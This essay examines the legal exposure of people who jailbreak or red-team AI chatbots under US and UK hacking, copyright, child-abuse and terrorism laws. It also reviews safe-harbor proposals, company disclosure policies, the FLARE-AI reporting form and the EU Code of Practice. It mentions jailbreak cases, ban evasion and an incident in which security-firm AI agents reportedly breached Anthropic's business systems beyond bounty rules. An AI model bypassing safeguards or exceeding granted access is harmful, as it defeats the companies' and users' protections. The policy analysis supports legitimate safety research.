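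Testers more often cite a February 2024 court filing in which OpenAI said The New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts" that broke its terms of use. The Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, using examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles, and OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss parts of the case.

OpenAI called the Times's research hacking to try to discredit the evidence against it in the newspaper's lawsuit. Its arguments for dismissal were about copyright and related claims, and it did not sue the Times under the CFAA. Longpre and colleagues overstate this when they describe it as an attempt to get the lawsuit dismissed because the research was hacking.

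Still, researchers had some reason to be alarmed. Much like any jailbreaker checking a company's claims, the Times had kept prompting the product until it did something its maker says it shouldn't. OpenAI responded by describing this in the language of a serious crime, which a graduate student can't dismiss as easily as a newspaper with a large legal department can.

### The Justice Department's promise

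Since 2022, the Justice Department has directed prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must work solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the findings mainly to promote security or safety. Most careful chatbot testers would see themselves as meeting these conditions. A jailbreaker who posts a working technique on the day of a model's release, and who thinks guardrails are pointless, might have trouble meeting the last one.

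Albert and colleagues point out that the department could also withdraw the policy at any time. The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and some states have their own hacking laws, such as California's, which closely resembles the CFAA.

Existing protections may also leave out tests for discrimination, inaccuracy or offensive content, because these aren't necessarily security flaws, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The person who found the instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore criticism of Elon Musk exposed a false claim about the product, but that is hard to call a security vulnerability. After the 2024 copyright ruling, the Center reported that the department was exploring protections for people who disclose flaws in AI systems.

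### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

British testers face a similar problem under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes it an offence to gain access to a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorized. Access is unauthorized if the person lacks consent for access "of the kind in question". That wording gives prosecutors more scope than *Van Buren* does in the US, because someone with permission to chat with a model arguably still lacks permission to extract its hidden instructions. A tester who has read the terms of service would also find it harder to deny knowing that the access was unauthorized.

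The Act has no defense for research in the public interest, and British security firms have complained about that for years. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards. If ministers write it with conventional software in mind, the defense could leave out tests for bias and other misbehavior, which the American policy may also miss.

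### Copyright law and the 2024 ruling

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids Americans to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one covering research into bias in generative AI. The industry group Hacking Policy Council and the bug bounty company HackerOne supported the petition and wanted the exemption to cover other harmful outputs too.

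They worried that a safety filter might count as such a technical measure, which would make a jailbreak illegal circumvention. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) records the arguments on both sides. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. Opponents included a coalition of copyright owners and the bodies that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption, which feared the exemption might extend to disc players with built-in AI.

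Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing the request, although she called the research important and thought it probably didn't infringe anyone's copyright. She argued that section 1201 wasn't what was stopping the researchers, because they depended on services that companies control, and a company could still close their accounts if the exemption existed. In support, she cited a sentence from Longpre and colleagues, whom the petitioners had also cited, saying that legal protection doesn't prevent suspensions.

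Perlmutter also doubted that jailbreaking counts as circumvention under Section 1201, which protects access to copyrighted works. It wasn't clear that someone chatting with a model ever gets access to the underlying program. The encryption licensors, arguing the other side, had similarly said that getting past a guardrail gives the user no more access to the software than they had before.

The Librarian of Congress adopted Perlmutter's recommendations in full in October 2024. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the refusal to exempt AI security research was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Perlmutter's recommendation differed from that of the National Telecommunications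 and Information Administration, which the Office consults on exemption requests.

Some of the losing side, including HackerOne in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, welcomed the Office's view that common testing methods don't violate section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, writing about a campaign the Hacking Policy Council helped run, lists three such methods: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how many requests a user can send. A researcher who receives a legal threat over any of these can now point to the Office's reasoning.

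The Copyright Office's explanation of why section 1201 doesn't apply gives testers less protection than an exemption would. The Office relied on evidence it described as thin in places, and a court with better evidence might reach a different conclusion. The ruling also covers only section 1201. Opening a new account after a ban may be legal under copyright law and still be unauthorized access under the CFAA.

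Researchers who break encryption for purposes other than security remain at legal risk. Those who used a weaker model to recover AI models' encrypted private reasoning came closer to breaking encryption than someone who only types prompts, but they could probably defend their work as security research, which has its own exemption.

In the round now under way, the Copyright Office proposed on October 28, 2026, to renew all but one of the existing exemptions, and it sorted the requests for new or broader ones into ten groups. U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives supporters until December 7, 2026, to submit evidence, opponents until February 22, 2027, and supporters until March 22 to reply. The Office's summary does not mention AI research. Any exemptions it grants will apply from October 2027 to October 2030. Perlmutter's reasoning suggests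 that another petition about jailbreak prompts would fail unless the researchers can show that section 1201, rather than a company's terms, is stopping them.

### Content that is a crime to produce

For most jailbreaks, the legal risk depends more on how the tester got the output than on the output itself. The main exception is child sexual abuse material. The only way to test whether an image generator will produce it is to prompt for it, and if the safeguard fails, the tester has an illegal image. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly prompting a model for certain content can be a crime in some jurisdictions, even when the purpose is red teaming. A company's promise not to sue doesn't remove this risk, because the state decides whether to prosecute.

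American federal law provides a narrow defense for someone who possesses fewer than three child sexual abuse images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. The defense was not designed for systematic testing, which might need hundreds of attempts to measure how often a safeguard fails. The Hacking Policy Council had warned that existing protections might not cover this kind of test, but an exemption from copyright law wouldn't have removed the criminal risk.

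In Britain, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent image of a child, including a realistic computer-generated one. In November 2025 the government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce such images.

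This is a sensible way to handle the most dangerous subject, since few people would want a general right to generate abuse images in the name of research. But it helps only the organizations that ministers choose. A hobbyist who suspects that a company's safeguards against these images are weak still can't lawfully check, so on this subject the public has to rely on developers, authorized testers and the police.

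Testers can also face legal risk for the text they obtain. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Parliament has since specified that journalism and academic research can be such an excuse. A reporter who asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions to test its maker's claims therefore has a stronger defence than an amateur who saves the same answer to show friends on Discord.

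### Cathedral and the limits of permission

A company can invite testers and still dispute what it allowed them to do. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken its bug bounty rules, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

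This was a break-in rather than a jailbreak, and Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for cases like it. A court would much more readily find that someone had bypassed an access restriction by getting into a company's payroll records than by prompting a chatbot.

A bug bounty gives jailbreakers permission to test only on the company's conditions. A tester who goes beyond them may lose the bounty's protection, even if they follow the profession's general standards. In 2024, according to Longpre and colleagues, Anthropic and Meta both reserved the "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Under such a rule, the company whose weaknesses a researcher has exposed also settles any dispute over whether the researcher deserves protection.

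Anthropic also has a fair argument. The customers whose details were exposed had not agreed to take part in research, and presumably the maker of the third-party software had not either. A company can't give permission for them just by running a bounty.

### Known cases and reported fears

The documented penalty for people who only type prompts is losing their account. Pliny has published jailbreaks for years under a well-known pseudonym, NBC News described its method to OpenAI in writing, and Kuszmar put his own name to his findings. The companies responded with statements, fixes or silence, and none is known to have sued.

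Researchers nevertheless report fearing more than a ban. In 2024, more than 350 people signed an open letter asking for legal protection. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose milder topics, shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, or waited to see what happened to others first. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, who were campaigning for protection and had a reason to emphasize the danger. But as they acknowledge, they heard mainly from people who had gone ahead with their research, so they were less likely to hear from anyone who had given up out of fear.

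Better evidence comes from a footnote in which the Hacking Policy Council (2024) quoted a jailbreaking study by Deng, Liu and colleagues. The researchers wrote that they had run only a small experiment because of limits on requests and the risk of suspension. A smaller experiment gives a less reliable success rate, so the result was less reliable partly because they feared losing their accounts. They did not mention prosecution.

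The lack of lawsuits is only moderately reassuring, because companies can frighten people with letters that never become public. Albert and colleagues point to an archive of decades of such threats against conventional security researchers. They also cite a 2017 study that found evidence that legal risk discourages conventional security research. A hobbyist who gets a letter mentioning the CFAA may delete their post whether or not the company could have won in court.

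On the available evidence, a tester who uses their own account, stays away from illegal content and doesn't disrupt the service is unlikely to face anything worse than a ban. A lawsuit is possible but would be unusual. Someone who evades a ban, borrows another person's credentials or generates abuse images takes a much more serious risk, and good intentions may not protect them.

Even account bans can distort what the public learns. Longpre and colleagues found that most independent testing focused on OpenAI's and Meta's models. OpenAI's were capable, widely used and easy to reach through an API, while Meta's could be downloaded, so researchers could attack them without risking an account. A company that bans testers quickly may therefore have fewer published failures than a more tolerant competitor and look safer.

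## Safe harbor proposals and the protections now on offer

An AI company could remove much of this risk by promising not to sue or ban people who test its models in good faith. Lawyers call such a promise a safe harbor, and many software companies already make one to security researchers. In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers for a legal safe harbor to protect researchers from lawsuits and a technical safe harbor to protect them from losing their accounts.

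The same month, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor. According to a Stanford HAI brief by the people who wrote the letter, those who tested ordinary software could rely on company promises, established customs for disclosing flaws and the Justice Department's charging policy, but those who tested AI for safety had nothing comparable. Many researchers wanted protection, though the signatures don't show how many had ever needed it.

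A safe harbor matters most to someone without a lawyer or university to help them. Suppose an unaffiliated person finds that a chatbot gives dangerous chemistry advice, reports it to the company and publishes the finding 90 days later. The proposals and promises made since 2024 differ greatly in how they would treat this person.

### The legal safe harbor

Under the 2024 proposal, a company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. It would make four specific commitments:

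- to bring no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for bypassing technical protections;
- to treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws;
- to waive the parts of its terms that forbid the research, for that purpose only;
- to make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if somebody else takes legal action.

Jailbreakers probably benefit most from the commitment on authorization, because American courts haven't settled whether using prompts to bypass a model's safeguards counts as unauthorized access.

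In return, researchers would test only the systems the company has opened to testing and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. Anyone who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

Longpre and colleagues started from the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research and widened it to cover testing for any behavior that a company's usage policy forbids, so a test for hate speech would qualify even if the result wasn't considered a security flaw. They also insisted that the company not be the only judge of good faith. If a dispute reached court, researchers would have to show they had followed the rules. The idea comes from an earlier proposal to protect people who study social media, in which protection depends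 on what researchers do, not who they are.

Criminals can't get safe harbor protection just by calling themselves researchers. Someone who extracts a recipe for a poison and tells nobody, for example, has broken the rule on prompt reporting and can't claim it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) takes the same approach, offering no blanket immunity and requiring testers to show they met the conditions. This resolves the problem only as far as lawsuits are concerned, but developers rarely sue over jailbreaks anyway, and a poisoner would face criminal charges more serious than a contract claim.

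The reply works less well for publication. The chemistry tester could follow every rule and, on day 91, publish a jailbreak that the company hasn't managed to fix. For the most dangerous subjects, a safe harbor could require testers to withhold the prompt, as NBC News did.

The legal safe harbor also covers only civil claims, not prosecution. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to issue clear guidelines and, where appropriate, their own safe harbors for testing whether models produce illegal content. They thought guaranteeing protection might require a statute.

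This gap is probably smaller than it sounds for the chemistry tester in the United States, because a prosecutor who alleged unauthorized access would have to explain why the company had authorized the research in writing. But the promise would not protect the tester from a law against possessing the answer itself, such as Britain's ban on collecting information useful to terrorists.

### The technical safe harbor

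The chemistry tester is more likely to lose an account than to face a lawsuit. Under the technical safe harbor, a company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It could not restrict research just because the results might hurt its interests. It would also offer a research access program with independent review. Suspended researchers could appeal, and the company would reinstate those it had wrongly suspended.

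This is much harder to run than the legal safe harbor. A court can examine a tester's conduct a year later, but a company that sees an account asking repeatedly about nerve agents has to decide that day whether to close it. When it launched a program to give trusted cybersecurity defenders more access, OpenAI acknowledged that defensive and harmful requests can look alike.

Longpre and colleagues accepted that companies need a way to tell research from misuse, and suggested letting trusted outside organizations decide who gets access. A university or nonprofit would receive API keys, choose which researchers could use them and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Longpre's group thought the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing resources,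 could help choose the organizations. They conceded that a company might still accept only a few organizations or leave out its critics.

They also sketched a system of registration and appeals, which would work as follows.

1. Before testing, researchers register their names, API key, institution, topics and timetable, with evidence of their affiliation.
2. If the company's systems flag an account, staff look for a registration. If there is none, the company can suspend the account.
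3. If there is one, staff check whether the account belongs to a recognized research institution, whether the forbidden requests match the registered plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules.
4. A company that still has concerns can suspend the account and send its reasons to the researcher's institution or supervisor.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who applies published criteria within a set time, such as 30 days. If necessary, the company can ask the head of the department whether the institution stands by the work.

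A doctoral student could use this system without much trouble. The chemistry tester hasn't registered, perhaps because they came across the problem by accident, so the company could suspend their account at the second step. Registering beforehand wouldn't have helped much, because the tester doesn't belong to a recognized institution. An anonymous tester couldn't fill in the form.

Longpre and colleagues argued that legal protection should depend on conduct, but they made account protection depend largely on credentials. They softened this by proposing that the list of recognized institutions include nonprofits such as EleutherAI, which might agree to vouch for an outsider. A simpler remedy would be to open the appeal to people who hadn't registered. The chemistry tester could then point to a report that the company received before it closed the account. Someone planning a poisoning is unlikely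 to have sent one. The company would have more appeals to read, some from liars, but it would only have to consider people who had reported something useful.

### What companies' own terms offered

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers as they stood in early 2024. None promised full protection for research into a model's behavior.

| Developer | Protection for testers | Explained how it enforces its rules | Gave users some reason for a block | Heard appeals |
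|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only, with Anthropic judging good faith | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only, with Meta judging good faith | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No formal safe harbor, but permission to attack its models | No | No | No |

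OpenAI added model safety to its safe harbor in January 2024, after reading a draft of the proposal. This is good evidence that companies will sometimes improve their terms because outsiders ask. But Longpre and colleagues found it unclear which activities the new wording covered, and the word "academic" seems to leave out the chemistry tester. They emailed OpenAI to ask what research exemptions its usage policy allowed, and got no reply.

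Cohere, a smaller developer, had the most useful rule for an amateur. Its usage policy allowed deliberate attacks on its models if the tester immediately reported any forbidden output and used it only to document the attack responsibly. The policy didn't require credentials. But Cohere didn't promise not to take legal action, and it offered no appeal if it closed the tester's account anyway.

Since then, the largest companies have done more to expand the ways of reporting jailbreaks than to protect the people who report them. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a meaningful risk of abuse or harm, even if they aren't security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI distinguishes these problems from general bypasses of its content policy that have no clear effect on safety. A jailbreak that produces dangerous chemistry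 advice should therefore be more likely to qualify than one that produces obscene lyrics.

The chemistry tester would have more trouble finding out what protection applies, and could easily read two OpenAI pages before reaching the relevant one. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, updated in November 2025, welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" but contains no promise about lawsuits or accounts, and refers testers to the bounty program for the detailed rules. A separate policy, on assigning official numbers to security flaws, excludes jailbreaks and directs people to report them through dedicated channels.

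Anthropic's disclosure policy is clearer about publication. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks "only to coordinate on the timing", as quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. But the policy bars researchers from telling the public or a third party about a flaw without notice from the company. If Anthropic never gave that notice, the chemistry tester could wait 90 days and still break the policy by publishing.

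The policy also limits researchers to the actions "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. That makes sense for a break-in, where one entry is proof enough and a second only puts more data at risk. But one successful jailbreak shows little about how often the safeguard fails. The chemistry tester might need a hundred attempts to produce a useful rate, and making them could break the rule. The policy defines good-faith research as testing information systems, so it is also unclear whether it covers a model's chemistry advice. Anthropic's separate program for Fable 5 jailbreaks is a safer route for the subjects it covers.

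### One report for every affected company

If the same jailbreak works on several chatbots, the chemistry tester also has to find the right reporting form for each company. Several researchers behind the 2024 proposal addressed this problem in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, and have since built a reporting system. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

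They found that many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Those who did know had to work out which one to use. Google's bug bounty, for example, accepted three of its four categories of prompt attack and sent reports of forbidden content elsewhere. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously: Anthropic's program on HackerOne, the CERT Coordination Center and the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI.

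Few of the forms asked for everything a company needs. To fix a flaw in Claude, for example, Anthropic would want to know the version, the mode and whether the tester used the website, the API or another company's product, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Only CERT and Google asked whether the person had already published the flaw or was about to, though the people who handle reports considered this critical for deciding what to fix first.

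FLARE-AI replaces these forms with a single one that accepts any kind of flaw. Users first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Those who answer yes to the last question get guidance on contacting the right authorities, because sending the evidence through the form could itself be a crime. Everyone else gets questions suited to their case. Only six fields are compulsory, and the longest version has about 30.

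The system produces the report in a format that recipients' software can read, and suggests who should get it. The user can download the report or send it to as many companies, databases and coordinators as they choose. Users don't have to identify themselves, and the system doesn't store the report.

With this system, one submission could have reported Kuszmar's Inception jailbreak to every company on the same day. Instead, CERT reported it to some companies weeks later than to others. The chemistry tester could use the system anonymously and would have a dated report to show if anyone later questioned their good faith.

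But no company has to answer a FLARE-AI report, and sending one doesn't protect the sender from a lawsuit or a ban. Sending an unpatched jailbreak to more recipients also makes a leak more likely, as the PHP episode showed. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a central system could attract attackers, which is one reason not to store the reports.

It is too early to know whether the system works. The researchers asked security specialists to report real flaws through early versions of the form and used their complaints to improve it, but they haven't yet measured whether more people report flaws or whether companies fix them sooner. A form can clear up confusion about where to send a report, but the companies' silence in the CERT case may have had other causes.

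### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026. It comes closer to the 2024 legal proposal than anything else a company can now adopt by changing a setting. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also agree to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorized research.

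HackerOne's framework explicitly covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures. It also follows the 2024 proposal in holding that a company shouldn't decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two disagree, they are supposed to look to established best practices. HackerOne doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute, so a company could insist on its own reading until a court ruled otherwise.

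HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for conventional security research by default, but each program has to opt in to the one for AI. Anthropic's being a HackerOne customer, for example, doesn't by itself commit it to the AI safe harbor. Testers can check a program's page for a badge showing that it has opted in.

A company that voluntarily offers safe harbor can later withdraw it. HackerOne reduces this risk by requiring a program's managers to get its help to turn the AI safe harbor off, and by barring companies from retroactively removing protection from research that already qualified. The chemistry tester's day-one tests would therefore still be protected on day 90, though a retest to check whether the company had fixed the flaw might not be. The tester would be wise to save a dated copy of the page.

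Testers don't need credentials, because the definition of good faith concerns their purpose and conduct. Adopting the safe harbor doesn't change which products a program covers, so the program would already have to cover the chatbot. It also doesn't explicitly commit the company to keeping a tester's account open. The exemption from restrictive terms might imply that commitment, but a company could close an account without suing anyone.

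The protection also covers only systems the adopting company owns or controls. Suppose the chemistry advice came from a shop's customer service bot, which runs on a model from OpenAI. The shop could promise not to sue over its bot, but it couldn't make that promise for OpenAI, and the tester might not have known OpenAI was involved.

Like the 2024 proposal, the framework doesn't bind prosecutors. HackerOne had asked the Justice Department for more guidance on how its policy applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne has a commercial interest in getting companies to invite more testers, but other legal specialists read the policy the same way.

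### The European Union's Code of Practice

The strongest written promise against retaliation is in the EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which gives developers of the most advanced general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with their extra duties under the AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. The code's drafters assumed that this part would apply to only about five to 15 companies.

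Companies that sign the chapter agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. The evaluators also get the versions with the fewest safety measures and, where available, the models' written reasoning. A company can skip this if it has shown that the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed the full assessment.

Signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing or publishing. The promise covers lawsuits and account bans. To qualify, evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure and must not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse confidential user data, use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public, or threaten anyone with their findings.

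That procedure can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, so a tester who waits 90 days has normally waited more than long enough. But a company may insist on a longer delay when exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase a serious risk. The Code lists chemical weapons among such risks, so the exception could apply to the chemistry tester. The tester could reduce the risk by publishing only that the safeguard failed, without the technique or the answers.

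Signatories also can't train their models on an evaluator's prompts or the model's replies without the evaluator's express permission. This gives evaluators some say in how a company fixes a jailbreak, and they could hold back a few prompts to test the fix, as Transluce does.

The Code's definition of an independent evaluator includes individuals, so an amateur isn't automatically excluded. But companies choose evaluators from among applicants, using criteria they write and publish themselves. The promise not to retaliate is most naturally read as covering only the people they choose. On that reading, the chemistry tester, who never applied, has no protection. An anonymous applicant would struggle to show that they had no financial tie to the company. For official evaluations before release, the Code also requires significant expertise in the subject and proper security arrangements.

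Signing the Code is voluntary, but a signatory that broke the Code's promises would weaken its claim to be complying with the AI Act by following it. That gives the promises more force than a statement on a company's website. The retaliation clause gives evaluators no way to appeal, though, so someone who lost an account would probably have to complain to the company or persuade the EU's AI Office to look into it.

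The Code does encourage companies to hear from everyone else. Its examples of monitoring after release include bug bounties and anonymous reporting channels. A signatory could therefore accept the chemistry tester's report, use it to fix the model and close the tester's account without clearly breaking the promise not to retaliate.

### Bills in the United States

No American legislature seems close to giving the chemistry tester a safe harbor. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, published in August 2026 by the disclosure project disclose.io, examined ten measures from seven states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They require large developers to, among other things, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. None of them imposes liability on independent researchers or protects them. Any mention of good faith in the measures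 refers to developers' statements or to employees who report wrongdoing.

The article is mainly about people who use AI to test other software. It warns that a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks indirectly affects them by giving developers another reason to refuse ambiguous requests. The article calls this an inference, since no state law orders companies to block such requests. The same pressure could affect someone testing a model's chemistry safeguards, because a company that must account for weapons risks may find it safer to close a suspicious account than to investigate it.

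Connecticut's law comes closest to solving the problem for security testers. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorization, so an authorized test doesn't count as one. But a developer can still treat the test as misuse. The definition also wouldn't help a jailbreaker whose test the company never authorized.

The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, contained no provision for security research. Supporters had been asking Congress for a safe harbor since at least June 2024. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not for AI safety research.

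A proposed House amendment would help the companies instead. The text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would exempt firms from antitrust law when they share information about AI security risks in good faith. That might make a developer more willing to warn its competitors about a jailbreak. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that developers do so now. The exemption covers dealings between organizations and gives no comparable protection to the person who found the flaw.

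California has considered two easily confused kinds of legal protection, one for researchers and one for companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supported a safe harbor like the one in the open letter, and specified in a footnote that it meant protection for outside researchers. SB 813, a California bill backed by the nonprofit Fathom, would have set up voluntary testing panels to certify AI products, with legal protection for the companies that took part. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), the bill didn't pass that year, and Fathom planned to return with a new version. A company certified under such a scheme could gain protection without promising anything to the chemistry tester.

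California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the state's emergency services office to let anyone report a "critical safety incident". The chemistry tester could file a report, but a chatbot's answer might not qualify if nobody had acted on it. Reporting it would also not stop the company from closing the tester's account.

The US standards agency NIST came closer to the 2024 proposal in a January 2025 draft, advising developers to adopt a disclosure policy and a safe harbor for outside safety researchers who act in good faith. The advice was voluntary, and NIST had not finalized it by August 2026. NIST also recommended extra support for "vetted" researchers. disclose.io wants companies to publish what vetting involves, so that people outside institutions can qualify.

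Companies can act before any of these legislatures do. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that they post explicit permission for testing, accept reports on a wide range of harms and promise not to retaliate. To cover the chemistry tester, a company would also have to extend the permission to people with no affiliation and commit to reviewing any account it closes after receiving a good-faith report. An anonymous tester could prove they sent the report by quoting its reference number.
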